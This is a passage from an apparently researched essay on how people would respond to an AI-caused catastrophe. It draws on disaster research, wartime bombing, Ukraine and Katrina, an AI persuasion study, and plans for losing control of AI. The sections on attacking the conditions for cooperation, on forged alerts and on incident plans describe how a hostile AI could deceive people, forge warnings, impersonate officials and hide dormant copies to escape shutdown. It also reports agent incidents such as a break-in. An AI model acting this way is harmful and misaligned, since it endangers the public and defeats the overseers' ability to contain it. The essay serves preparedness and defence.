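Yudkowsky and Soares take the objection furthest. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of the online notes to their book, they argue that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task, would not give a "warning shot", a limited or failed attack that alerts people in time. They think an AI able to kill everyone would not make the kind of clumsy mistake that lets a few heroes shut it down, so a much weaker system will almost certainly have caused any AI disaster that people survive.

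Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would draw the right lesson from such a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might reply that the terrorist was the danger, and that they must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares point to COVID-19, which some experts thought a laboratory leak might have caused. As of August 2025, research that makes viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted. They think AI's existing warning signs drew little reaction because each one looked minor, and they write that the destruction an AI causes does not grow in proportion to its progress toward superintelligence.

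They don't rule out that a shock could help. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the moment to do it, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Politicians already worried about superintelligence could similarly use a smaller AI disaster to ban it.

Most of this argument concerns governments and companies, and disaster research gives little reason to reject it. Quarantelli also thought that organisations cope worse than individuals. Neighbours could dig one another out of the rubble even if their governments learned nothing from the disaster.

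Jakub Kraus, who writes about AI policy, doubts that the attack would go unnoticed. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), his review of the book, points out that Sable can solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing. Its plague lasts for years and nobody suspects an AI. Kraus finds this implausible, because job losses, deepfake scams or a bioterrorist attack would probably have alarmed people first. He also sees no good reason to expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs strong enough to win.

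If AIs' abilities grow gradually, there should be a period when they can attempt something dangerous and visibly fail. The agent incidents of 2026 fit this, since people traced the break-in at Hugging Face. But the incidents don't show that more capable agents would fail as visibly. Much depends on whether AI systems learn to hide their failures before they can do serious harm.

### Defenders with AI of their own

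In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to a different assumption, that everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are while the scenario's leading AI gains almost godlike powers. He points out that medicine in the same scenario has cured cancer, and even ageing, by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

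Buterin's main example is the silent bioweapon attack of 2030. He guesses that better air quality could cut transmission by a factor of 4, quick tests that prompt infected people to isolate by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 others, about as many as with measles, each would now infect fewer than one (15 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.83), and the disease would die out. The factor of 18 is too high if the measures overlap, for instance if people who isolate go on infecting their families in homes without filters. Buterin would also have laboratories continuously check the environment for unknown viruses, which would make a secret release harder.

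He doesn't expect people to win such a war cleanly. He thinks a high chance of partial failure might be enough to deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose. Even that depends on three things:

- Local authorities must run physical security, and the attacker must not control all of them.
- The attacker must not be able to hack every defence at once.
- The attacker must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

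He proposes protecting people's judgement with AI that runs on their own devices, is loyal to them and checks what they read. A Taiwanese app called Message Checker already does a simple version of this for rumours and suspicious links. If there isn't time to equip everyone, he would start with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

Buterin concedes that many of his measures look unrealistic on a short timetable, and his case is weakest if one AI gets far ahead of the rest. According to Kraus's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody knows how to keep the defending AIs on people's side, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another instead. Even good defensive tools help only if people act on what the tools find, which the committee in *AI 2027* fails to do.

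### Civilians under bombing

Human attackers have planned attacks on civilians many times, and researchers studied the results closely in the Second World War. Bombing forces chose the night, the city and the weapon, and their commanders hoped to break people's will as well as destroy their factories.

Before the Second World War, British officials expected German bombing to cause mass panic. In *Air raids and the crowd* (2016), Edgar Jones of King's College London describes a 1937 estimate that 60 days of bombing would kill 600,000 people and wound 1.2 million. In the whole war, 60,595 British civilians died. Officials also feared "a disorderly general flight" from London and planned to send some 17,000 troops and 20,000 reserve constables to control it. The Germans bombed London nightly for eight months, but the mass flight did not happen.

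How well people coped is still in dispute. The historian Angus Calder found fear and paranoia "bordering on panic" in 1940, and Clive Ponting thought the "Blitz spirit" owed more to propaganda and censorship than to reality. One well-known report found no significant rise in mental illness, but the government had commissioned it to persuade the Americans that Britain was still resolute. *Civilian Morale During the Second World War* (Durodie, Jones and colleagues, 2004) re-examined wartime assessments and medical papers. It found little evidence that admissions for mental illness rose appreciably, but could not rule out an increase in physical complaints caused by stress, such as indigestion.

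In *Public Panic and Morale* (2006), the same team concluded that panic was rare and arose only in particular circumstances. They attribute this to the public's active part in its own defence, but also to the German bombers' inability to deliver a concentrated attack over a wide area. Most civilians were likely to survive, and in London the dead made up 0.3 per cent of the population. A capable AI might not have the Luftwaffe's limits. The Germans also never dropped gas, the weapon that British officials feared most and the closest wartime equivalent of an invisible attack.

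Germany suffered far more. The U.S. government's Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that air attacks killed at least 305,000 people there and left 7.5 million homeless. Germans lost faith in victory and in their leaders, but worked efficiently for as long as they had the means. The Survey attributed their continued work partly to the power of a police state, so the German case is poor evidence of willing cooperation, though it does count against general collapse.

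The findings from Japan are less reassuring. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on Japanese Morale* (1947) reports that many people abandoned their posts as fire fighters when raids overwhelmed the defences. More than 8.5 million people, about a quarter of the urban population, left the cities. They went where they had family or other connections, and their hosts generally received them well, so most of them were not fleeing in panic. But people also lost confidence in one another and became "obsessed with finding individual solutions" to their own problems. The bombing was not the only cause, since food was short, the war was going badly and the government suppressed the news.

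The Survey relied mainly on a sample survey that implied bombs had killed about 900,000 people, while a corrected figure from Japanese sources is about 330,000. People's reports of their neighbours' behaviour may also be unreliable. Still, the decline in trust resembles the later stages of a famine more than the first days after an earthquake. An attacker with months to act might destroy solidarity even if a single blow would not.

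The Survey describes the reaction to the atomic bombs in Hiroshima and Nagasaki as "indescribable terror and panic". The psychologist Irving Janis drew heavily on the same interviews with survivors. According to the summary of his findings in *Human Factors in Tactical Nuclear Combat* (Vineberg, 1965), a few terrified people behaved in a disorganised way for a short time, but there was little sign of mass panic or antisocial behaviour. Both accounts rely on survivors' memories, and they are compatible if the Survey was describing what people felt and Janis what they did.

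Vineberg also reports that in wartime, people who narrowly escaped a bomb or saw others die tended to become more fearful. People who heard the sirens and explosions but came to no harm tended to become more confident, and in Britain their fear declined even as the raids grew heavier. If an AI incident hurt a few people, nearly everyone else would only hear about it in the news, which would put them in the second group's position. If they responded as that group did, a series of small warning shots would leave them less alert.

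### Volunteers in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a more recent test, with an opponent that could see how civilians were organising and respond. Interfax-Ukraine's *Some 80% of Ukrainians help to defend Ukraine* reports a poll taken two weeks into the invasion, in which 39 per cent said they were helping people and the army as volunteers and 37 per cent were giving money. *Ukraine Wartime National Surveys* (Onuch, Doyle and colleagues, 2022) asked a representative sample in May what they had done since the invasion. It found that 31.6 per cent had volunteered in their community, 60 per cent had donated and 5.8 per cent had joined the territorial defence.

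The later survey covered a longer period and should have found more volunteers, so the questions or the samples must have differed. Surveys may also overstate volunteering, because few people in a country under invasion like to tell an interviewer that they have done nothing. Charity registrations don't depend on such answers, and Chatham House, the London policy institute, cites a count of 6,367 new Ukrainian charities in 2022, eight times as many as the year before.

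At the start of the invasion, some volunteers acted against official advice to leave threatened cities. Larysa Pylgun, who studies how people organised that spring, told memo.site (2025) that Ukraine survived only because society did not listen, though this is a participant's judgement rather than a measurement. In a study that the University of Sydney (2023) describes, a volunteer said that the whole point was to work around the barriers that held the army back.

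Ukrainians also had practice at organising. RTI International, a research institute, attributes the rapid growth in volunteering to a civil society that was already strong before 2022. Many had first organised in 2014, when the war began in the east. A population facing its first attack might manage less.

Ukraine's volunteer effort has lasted, with some signs of fatigue. *Comprehensive Care*, from Gender in Detail, reports that more than half of employed men and women did volunteer or charitable work at least once a month in 2024. Ukrinform's *Over 70% of Ukrainians engaged in volunteering efforts since war-start* reports that 34 per cent of donors had cut their contributions. In Chatham House surveys, the share of regional organisations active in recovery work fell from 76 per cent in 2024 to 62 per cent in 2025, which people in the field attribute partly to burnout.

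Ukraine and the Blitz are good evidence that people can cooperate against an opponent who chooses when and where to attack. But in both, everyone knew that an attack was under way and who was behind it, so neither shows what people do when the attacker can pass for a friend.

### Out-talking the experts

The best evidence on whether an AI could persuade people comes from four studies by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, covers 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people the persuaders tried to convince.

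In three of the studies, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. People then rated the proposal again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. For comparison, some people chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It outperformed the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Among people initially opposed to a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to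 the different groups of human persuaders.

Hackenburg and colleagues then narrowed the gap to 4.1 points by coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

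The advantage therefore seems to come from making more claims. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

In the fourth study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

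In September 2026 the team re-surveyed 2,782 people from the first three studies, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the team could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. It also detected no effect on a new donation. This is reassuring about elections held months later, but less so about an attack, where an AI might need people to believe it for only an hour.

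The experiment probably makes the AI look more persuasive than it would be in a crisis. People had agreed to take part, gave a stranger their full attention and had no neighbour to consult. They were discussing policies, not deciding whether to leave a burning street. The authors say the AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts.

### Attacking the conditions for cooperation

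An AI that wanted to prevent people from helping one another could work on each of the four conditions for cooperation.

1. **People see the same danger.** An AI could choose a weapon without immediate symptoms, make an attack look like an accident, or tell each group a different story about who was to blame. Physical effects are harder to disguise than messages. Patients still arrive at hospitals, and doctors in different countries can compare them. Buterin's virus monitoring would help for the same reason, provided that the attacker did not control all of the monitors.

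2. **They know that they face it together.** An attacker could spread small harms over many places, so that each looked like private bad luck, or cut communications. Japan's government did something similar to its own people when it kept news of the atomic bombs close to the two cities for a time. Battery radios would help, as in the Spanish blackout, unless the AI could imitate the stations. People who can walk to a neighbour's house don't need a radio.

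3. **They can recognise one another.** An AI could imitate a relative's voice or an official's orders. This is a serious weakness, because people in disasters tend to look for someone to obey. Vineberg notes that they will occasionally follow a mistaken order blindly, and that leaders' errors may then go uncorrected. Groups of people who already know each other are much harder to imitate. The San Diego volunteers and the New York boat crews both relied on such ties, as did many groups in Ukraine.

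4. **They expect somebody to return the help.** Fake videos of looting could persuade people that everyone else had turned selfish, and an AI could reward those who broke ranks, as it does with vaccines in Clymer's story. People who see help with their own eyes are less likely to believe the videos. In Ukraine, 83 per cent say that they can rely on their community or neighbours, according to Chatham House, though several years of war also show that helpers get tired.

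All four forms of resistance are strongest face to face. It would therefore be hard for an AI that can act only through networks to stop people on one street from cooperating, but much easier for it to keep two cities from agreeing on what was happening. Its advantage would grow with every task people had already handed to machines.

### What forged alerts would do

False alarms sent to cause chaos would more likely make people stop responding. Bayes' rule, which gives the chance that something is true after new evidence arrives, shows why. The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from a study.

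Suppose that a town faces a real danger on one day in 1,000, and that officials send an alert on 90 per cent of those days. On a day without danger, someone sends an alert by mistake one time in 10,000. The chance that a given alert is true is the rate of true alerts divided by the rate of all alerts:

(0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.0001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.90

Nine alerts in ten are true, so anyone who gets one should act. Now suppose that an AI forges alerts, so that a false one arrives on one safe day in 100:

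(0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.08

Officials are as reliable as before, but only about one alert in twelve is now true. A family that would leave home only if the chance of danger is at least 10 per cent will now stay. It may still do something easy, such as closing the windows.

Panic flight is unlikely, because someone who thinks an alert is probably fake doesn't feel in immediate danger. The family is more likely to behave like the nursing home residents who had heard too many false alarms. British civilians also grew lax during months without an attack. According to Jones, about 75 per cent carried gas masks when war broke out, and 5 per cent did by the spring of 1940.

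Before people learned that the alerts were unreliable, they might obey the first forged ones, especially if the threat was invisible. A planning AI could use this once to send people towards the danger. A forged all-clear might also do more harm than any number of false alarms.

A separate check restores much of the lost trust. Suppose a neighbour goes to look and reports danger 80 per cent of the time when it is real and 2 per cent of the time when it is not. Her report multiplies the odds by 40 (0.8 ÷ 0.02) and raises the chance that the alert is true from 8 per cent to about 78 per cent. If the AI can forge her message as well, so that it arrives equally often whether or not there is danger, the chance stays at 8 per cent. Going to look also helps only with dangers she can see, such as a fire or a flood, and not with a virus.

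### Which scenarios the research can inform

One AI catastrophe might pass through several stages. *AI 2027*, for example, begins with a hidden danger and ends with an instantly lethal one.

The research is most informative about sudden, visible attacks, such as an AI shutting down a power grid, crashing hospital computers or striking a city in a way that leaves many survivors. It gives good reason to expect people to check what is happening, look for their families and help those nearby, at least in the first hours and days. If the attacks continued, wartime bombing and Ukraine would be better guides than earthquakes, and the Japanese evidence would be a reason not to expect solidarity to last indefinitely. Nearly all of this evidence comes from events in which some region could still send help.

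If an AI hides its attack, studies of how people act in danger are of little use, because people don't know they are in any. Studies of delay and misplaced trust are more useful, because they suggest how long a hidden attack could go unchallenged. The research on how people act in danger becomes useful again if someone exposes the attack, as the whistleblower does in *AI 2027*, but by then people may no longer have the means to act.

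Love Canal and the *Exxon Valdez* spill are closer to a slow loss of control to AI than tornadoes are. They suggest that people would take years to agree that there was a problem and would quarrel over who had caused it. But there are few such cases, and in none of them did the source of the harm plan anything.

If an AI's attack killed everyone within hours, nobody would be left to help a neighbour, and the research would not apply. If the attack partly failed, as Buterin thinks likely, the survivors would face a catastrophe in Quarantelli's sense. The research would be some guide to its first days but not to the months that follow.

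## What does this mean for warning the public and preparing for AI-caused crises?

People cope better with a danger when someone warns them in time. Officials or companies usually learn of a hidden danger first, and their response depends heavily on how they expect the public to react. Some have kept quiet or sent in troops because they expected riots and stampedes.

### Elite panic

Writers nearly always attribute panic to the general public. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) suggested that elites may also fear a public panic, cause one, or panic themselves. They drew partly on their own research into the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Clarke had written earlier that the federal government was reluctant to inform the public fully during those attacks.

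Officials behaved like this long before anyone had a name for it. After the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, Mayor Eugene Schmitz authorised deadly force against looters, while soldiers themselves looted Chinatown. After the 1964 Alaska earthquake, the Anchorage police suspended search and rescue and hastily deputised extra people to deal with a crime wave they thought inevitable, while most residents were busy responding to the emergency.

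A mayor who sends police to guard shops isn't fleeing, so he isn't panicking by the strict definition disaster researchers apply to crowds. Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive". Its most useful part is the prediction that officials who expect disorder, even on thin evidence, will hold back information and put force ahead of rescue. Agencies also have a motive to expect disorder, because it gives them a reason to keep information and authority at the top.

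### Hurricane Katrina

Researchers cite Hurricane Katrina more than any other case. The storm struck on 29 August 2005, the levees broke, and most of New Orleans flooded. Many of the people who had not left ended up in the Superdome stadium or the city's Convention Center.

Sun (2013) recounts in *Disaster Mythology and Availability Cascades* that, after Hurricane Katrina, the police superintendent claimed babies were being raped in the Superdome. Mayor Ray Nagin said on Oprah Winfrey's show that hooligans were killing and raping people there. Other reports described snipers firing at tourists and police. Newspapers later checked these stories and found most of them wrong, but cable television had already broadcast them around the world.

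Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski (2006), in *Metaphors Matter*, analysed two weeks of stories in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the New Orleans *Times-Picayune*. Reporters first wrote about flooded New Orleans as if it were having a riot, then compared it to a war zone and the rescuers' task to fighting insurgents in Iraq. In one widely circulated set of photographs, the captions described Black people as "looting" goods and white people doing the same thing as "finding" them. Wen (2025) calls the episode a moral panic, in which officials and the media demonised people who were already marginalised, most of them poor and Black.

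Officials were reacting largely to unfounded rumours. On 1 September, they moved emergency services from search and rescue to dealing with looting, and Governor Kathleen Blanco warned that veterans of the Iraq War would shoot looters. President George W. Bush sent in the Army. Ferrara, Stillman and Villmoare (2012) found in *The Prison City of New Orleans* that concern for law and order shaped rescue and aid during the first two weeks. The authorities set up a temporary detention centre, Camp Greyhound, while survivors still needed help.

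Sun explains the spread of such stories as an "availability cascade". People judge an event more likely when they hear about it often, and then repeat it, so others hear it more often too. In New Orleans, reporters could quote a police chief and the police could see their fears confirmed on television, though neither group could easily check the stories.

Tierney and colleagues wrote within months of the hurricane. They called their findings preliminary and said nobody yet knew for certain what had happened. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, they also noted that nobody had completed a study of crime before and after the hurricane.

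*What Really Happened in New Orleans* (Brezina and Kaufman, 2008) provides better evidence, from a survey of 680 randomly selected evacuees conducted from 10 to 12 September 2005. Most people who had stayed in the city, including those who spent time in the Superdome, in the Convention Center or on an overpass, said that nobody had threatened them with violence. Those who failed to get out in time were no more likely to report a threat than those who had left before the storm. A sizeable minority could still have been threatened, and the survey couldn't include people who were murdered. But if violence had been as common as the news reports suggested, people in the Superdome should have reported far more threats than people who had left before the storm.

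### What people in New Orleans did

The Disaster Research Center sent a team to the region about three weeks after the storm. In *Rising to the Challenges of a Catastrophe*, Rodríguez, Trainor and Quarantelli (2006) combined the team's interviews with press reports, government documents and first-hand accounts. They concluded that some people behaved antisocially, but that most of the improvised behaviour was helpful. JoHo's *Rising to the Challenges of a Catastrophe by Rodriguez et al. (2006)* summarises their cases.

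The best known is a group of friends who called themselves the Robin Hood Looters. They got their families to safety, then stayed behind to rescue neighbours by boat and took food and other necessities from abandoned houses. They agreed to carry no weapons and to collect only the living. They eventually reached an understanding with the police and the National Guard, who took in the survivors the group brought them and gave the group ready-made meals.

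In another neighbourhood, people moved into a school with canned food, batteries and a radio. At first they let anyone in, but they threw out a few people who vandalised the building. They helped elderly people up to the roof, where helicopters could collect them. Over the radio they heard about shoot-outs and looting elsewhere in the city.

Hospitals had prepared for a hurricane and expected to be back to normal in about four days. But they had stored their extra food, water and generator fuel in basements, which flooded. Nurses fanned patients by hand after the air conditioning failed. At one hospital, people knocked down the light poles on the roof of a car park so that helicopters could land. The rumours frightened some staff so much that their hospitals gave them weapons. Private hospitals, which had more money, arranged helicopters early and had emptied their wards while patients in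 some public hospitals were still waiting.

These cases give a more believable picture than the television reports, but Quarantelli had been arguing for decades that people behave well in disasters, and he was now one of the researchers judging whether they had. The team chose which groups to describe, and few records existed for the neighbourhoods. It also had trouble deciding what counted as looting, since people who had taken food, water or boats didn't see it that way. One man told the centre's interviewers that about 75 per cent of the taking involved things people needed to survive, while an evacuated woman thought that 80 per cent of looters took luxury goods. Rodríguez and colleagues accept that existing gangs stole consumer goods.

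### What police and safety staff believe

Officials who believe disaster myths may overreact, so it matters how many of them hold these beliefs. Drury, Novelli and Stott, in *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies*, surveyed 448 people in the United Kingdom: 115 police officers, 46 civilian safety professionals such as emergency planners and coastguards, 120 football stewards, 89 members of the public and 78 students. Respondents rated statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly), so an average above 4 means a group leaned towards agreeing.

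| Statement | Police | Safety professionals | Football stewards | Public | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds panic in emergencies | 4.07 | 3.86 | 5.77 | 5.30 | 5.42 |
| Social order breaks down | 4.17 | 4.36 | 4.79 | 4.95 | 4.45 |
| Survivors wait helplessly | 2.92 | 3.33 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| Emergencies bring people together | 5.40 | 5.47 | 5.51 | 5.70 | 5.39 |
| Officials should restrict information | 2.76 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 3.47 | 3.38 |
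| Officials should use coercion | 3.95 | 4.02 | 5.63 | 4.89 | 4.26 |

The police and safety professionals were the most sceptical about panic, while the public and the football stewards were the most inclined to believe in it. This doesn't fit well with the idea that elites are especially prone to fear crowds. But stewards often stand at the exits, and they were also the most in favour of coercion.

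Every group also disagreed with restricting information, even those who believed that crowds panic. Across the whole sample, though, people who believed more strongly in panic were more willing to restrict information. This belief accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in their answers, and belief in disorder accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in support for coercion.

Both figures need some caution. One of the two statements about coercion mentioned "the tendency of crowds to panic", so anyone who believed in disorder would probably find it easier to accept. The team reached many of the police through training sessions and sympathetic colleagues, and recruited its stewards from two clubs. People answering a questionnaire may also favour openness more than they would at the start of a real emergency. In practice, many building managers and event stewards still use code words such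 as "Inspector Sands" so that the public won't know there is a fire.

### When the fear is justified

Officials sometimes have good reason to expect disorder. Within weeks of Katrina, Psychiatric Times (2005) argued that both altruism and violence are common after a disaster of that size. Reason's *Nightmare in New Orleans* compares two power cuts in New York. In 1965 people stayed calm, helped one another and committed less crime than usual, but in 1977 they looted shops and set fires.

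Hurricane Hugo is even stronger evidence against the claim that looting is a myth. On St. Croix in 1989, delinquent gangs began looting and many other residents joined in, openly and with their neighbours' approval. A police chief who had planned for looting would have been right there, and also in Concepción, Chile, after the 2010 earthquake.

New York lost power both times, so darkness alone can't explain the looting of 1977. Some researchers point to the anger and poverty already present in the city. The existing gangs on St. Croix also suggest that officials should judge the risk of looting by a place's recent history of riots or organised theft more than by rumours on television.

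Officials in New Orleans would have been right to expect some theft, but they acted on stories of snipers and mass rape, which were mostly false. They could have protected a few important sites, such as pharmacies, without pulling people off rescue work.

### Warnings that people don't trust

Officials may also hold back a warning because they fear causing panic. In the 1950 film *Panic in the Streets*, a health official hunts for carriers of plague in New Orleans while the authorities keep the outbreak secret from the public. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) argues that disaster films have repeated this plot ever since. It also reports that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Chinese officials asked the World Health Organization for help in informing the public "without causing panic", and that the organisation's declaration came days late. That delay may have had several causes. Bill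 de Blasio, then mayor of New York City, urged New Yorkers to go about their lives and later said that he had wanted to avoid panic.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania gave researchers a different reason to worry about poor information, because people evacuated from outside the area that officials considered at risk. Researchers now call this the "evacuation shadow" and have since seen it in many kinds of threat, including just before Hurricane Rita, a few weeks after Katrina. Tierney and colleagues explain that some of these people are cautious, while others do not fully understand or trust what officials have told them. Officials often treat these evacuations as panic.

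If mistrust enlarges the evacuation shadow, officials who contradict one another will probably cause more people to leave unnecessarily, and those people may block the roads for others in real danger. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, officials gave unclear and contradictory information, and many people came to believe that the government was playing down the radiation. In an AI incident, people far from any danger might similarly disconnect their devices or withdraw their savings because a company and a government had given them different accounts.

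### Plans for losing control of an AI

Researchers recently began writing plans for handling loss of control of AI, mostly in 2025 and 2026. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidental cases, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, from adversarial ones, in which an AI deliberately resists.

For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which work automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when their readings go outside safe limits. An AI that resists requires a sequence of deliberate steps, each authorised at a higher level than the one before:

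- **Class 0:** Staff monitor the AI more closely and isolate it, disrupting at most a single data centre.
- **Class 1:** Authorities shut down groups of data centres, parts of the network and autonomous robots.
- **Class 2:** Leaders shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic harm to prevent something worse. Billions of people might lose medical care, food or water.

Each measure would stay in place until officials confirmed the threat was gone. Class 2 measures would need approval from the highest political level, and an AI able to imitate a leader's voice could exploit such highly centralized command. Gruetzemacher also considers making shutdown the default if leaders could not reach the people who run the infrastructure. Under that rule, a storm that cut communications might black out a country by mistake.

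In his framework, the public are mainly people whom a shutdown would hurt. He wants governments to prepare supplies of food, medicine and power, much as disaster planners do, but for a whole nation. He says two RAND plans from 2025 focus on organisations' readiness and cooperation between institutions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), mostly at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call for broad emergency plans that are easy to carry out, but they mainly advise limiting what AI systems can access and do.

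Their scale of severity runs from "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, through "bounded" loss of control, which causes great damage, to "strict" loss of control, which includes human extinction. The public could contribute most in the bounded cases, where neighbours might keep people alive for days while technicians and officials worked on the problem.

For most people, a Class 1 shutdown would itself be the disaster. Phones and payments might stop with no visible cause, much as they did in the Spanish blackout. Officials would need to tell people in advance what to do, because the shutdown could cut off the usual ways of reaching them.

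Disaster myths could also make leaders wait too long. In a simplified version of their decision, they should shut systems down when

*p* × *D* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the AI will otherwise cause a catastrophe, *D* is the damage it would do and *C* is the damage from the shutdown itself. If *C* is a tenth of *D*, they should act once *p* passes 10 per cent. If they add imagined riots to the bill and believe that *C* is a fifth of *D*, they will wait until *p* passes 20 per cent. Gruetzemacher doesn't discuss riots, but he does argue that leaders will act more readily if they expect the harm from a shutdown to be manageable. Disaster research supports a low estimate of disorder, but only for the first days of a shutdown.

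### Prompt disclosure

In ordinary disasters, there is a strong case for warning people early, because they take time to check a warning. Early warnings are also somewhat easier for officials to defend politically, since in Drury and colleagues' survey even people who believed that the public panics in disasters mostly opposed restricting information.

A useful announcement says what has happened, what people should do and when they will hear more. People in Hawaii in 2018 lacked instructions, and Spaniards in 2025 most wanted to know the cause of the blackout. If officials don't know the cause, it is better to say so and name a time for the next bulletin than to guess and later contradict themselves.

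Companies hold the information in most AI incidents, and they may be slow to share it. OpenAI's agents edited a German wiki in May 2026, but the company made no public statement until 5 September. A company may also be slow for legal or commercial reasons, or because it has not yet traced the problem, so the delay alone does not show elite panic.

An AI that plans its attack gives officials a better reason for secrecy than fear of panic. Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue AI that hides dormant copies of itself and leaves a program to monitor the news and revive it when containment relaxes. Such an AI might also learn from a public warning that people had noticed it. Officials could reasonably keep the timing of a countermeasure secret for some hours. Keeping the danger itself secret for months would be much harder to justify, because people can't protect themselves from something they don't know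 about. How to balance secrecy and warning is conjecture, because no disaster agency has had to warn the public about an opponent that might read every message.

### Warnings that people can verify

Forged alerts would lead people to ignore real ones, so officials need a way to prove that a warning is theirs. They could agree on code words in person, or send the same message through two channels that share no equipment, such as a radio station and a police officer at the door. If an AI had an independent 10 per cent chance of forging the message on each channel, it would have a 1 per cent chance of forging both, but the second channel would add no protection if a single break-in let the AI control both.

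These ideas are conjecture too. The tests that matter would involve an attacker trying to defeat them, which a flood does not do.

Authentication also can't stop false reports that come from genuine officials, whether or not AI is involved. In New Orleans the false reports came from the real mayor and police superintendent, so even a perfect system would have passed their messages. Besides authentication, officials need people on the spot who can go and look, as staff did at the Lancaster railway bridge.

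### Communication without AI or the internet

Simple equipment has worked well in ordinary disasters. Most people in Spain got information from battery radios during the blackout. In New Orleans, firefighters and police divided the city into a grid and sprayed coded symbols on the roads so that everyone knew which square they were in. They also marked every building on dry land.

But radios can also spread rumours. The people in the New Orleans school heard on theirs that the city was full of looters, and kept helping one another anyway. Nobody has tested whether paper notices, messengers and local meetings could replace phones across a whole country for weeks, so recommendations to use them that way are guesses.

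### Support for local groups

Agencies help most when they give local groups equipment and a contact, and let them continue their work. The National Guard had this kind of arrangement with the Robin Hood Looters, and agencies lent equipment to citizens after the 1992 explosion in Guadalajara. Help should go first to the places with the least money, given how long the public hospitals in New Orleans waited for helicopters.

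The Japanese vigilantes of 1923 were local groups too, and some had police backing. Agencies that support local groups therefore have to correct rumours quickly and make clear that nobody may use force against a supposed enemy. This would matter more in an AI crisis, because people could easily suspect foreigners or the staff of an AI company.

Volunteers probably couldn't fix an AI failure, but they could check on elderly neighbours, share food and carry messages while technicians worked on it. This would only slightly extend what local groups already do.

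### Maharaj's list

The AI researcher Tegan Maharaj, who has a background in ecology, proposed a broader set of measures in a talk, *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*. She no longer believes that people can avoid every AI disaster. Some of her colleagues almost hope for one because they think nothing else will make others take the risks seriously, but the world's response to climate disasters makes her doubt that it would work. She wants people to prepare well enough to learn from a disaster without much suffering.

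She offered the list as a proposal and reported no tests. The table compares each measure with the nearest evidence from other emergencies.

| Measure | Nearest evidence | Status for an AI crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Warning systems | People check warnings before storms and floods, and many then act | Tested in ordinary disasters; conjecture if an AI forges alerts |
| Human backups and "back channels" | New Orleans hospitals kept caring for patients without power or records | Tested for days, not months |
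| Decentralised control of resources | Volunteers in San Diego and boat crews in New York | Tested locally |
| Multiple redundancy | Hospitals in New Orleans lost their reserves because they kept them all in basements | Partly tested |
| Drills | Few World Trade Center evacuees knew the right response to the alarm | Need well established; little evidence on what to practise |
| Off switches | Trading halts and reactor shutdowns | Tested on systems that do not resist |
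| Quarantine protocols | None close enough | Conjecture |
| AI-free safe zones, physical and online | None | Conjecture |
| More diverse decision-makers | None direct | Conjecture |

Maharaj wants each measure to exist at several levels, from a single household to a whole country, so that a failure at one level doesn't cause the others to fail. She also tried to choose measures that carry little risk of their own. Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable, and criminals can use published demonstrations of an AI's failures, but neither risk arises when a neighbourhood practises living without its phones.

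She does not think off switches will be enough on their own. By the time people need to switch an AI off, they will depend on it, and the economic cost will stop them unless they have a fallback. Gruetzemacher makes nearly the same argument about leaders and power grids. A hospital that can treat patients for a week using paper records can more easily disconnect the AI it normally uses.
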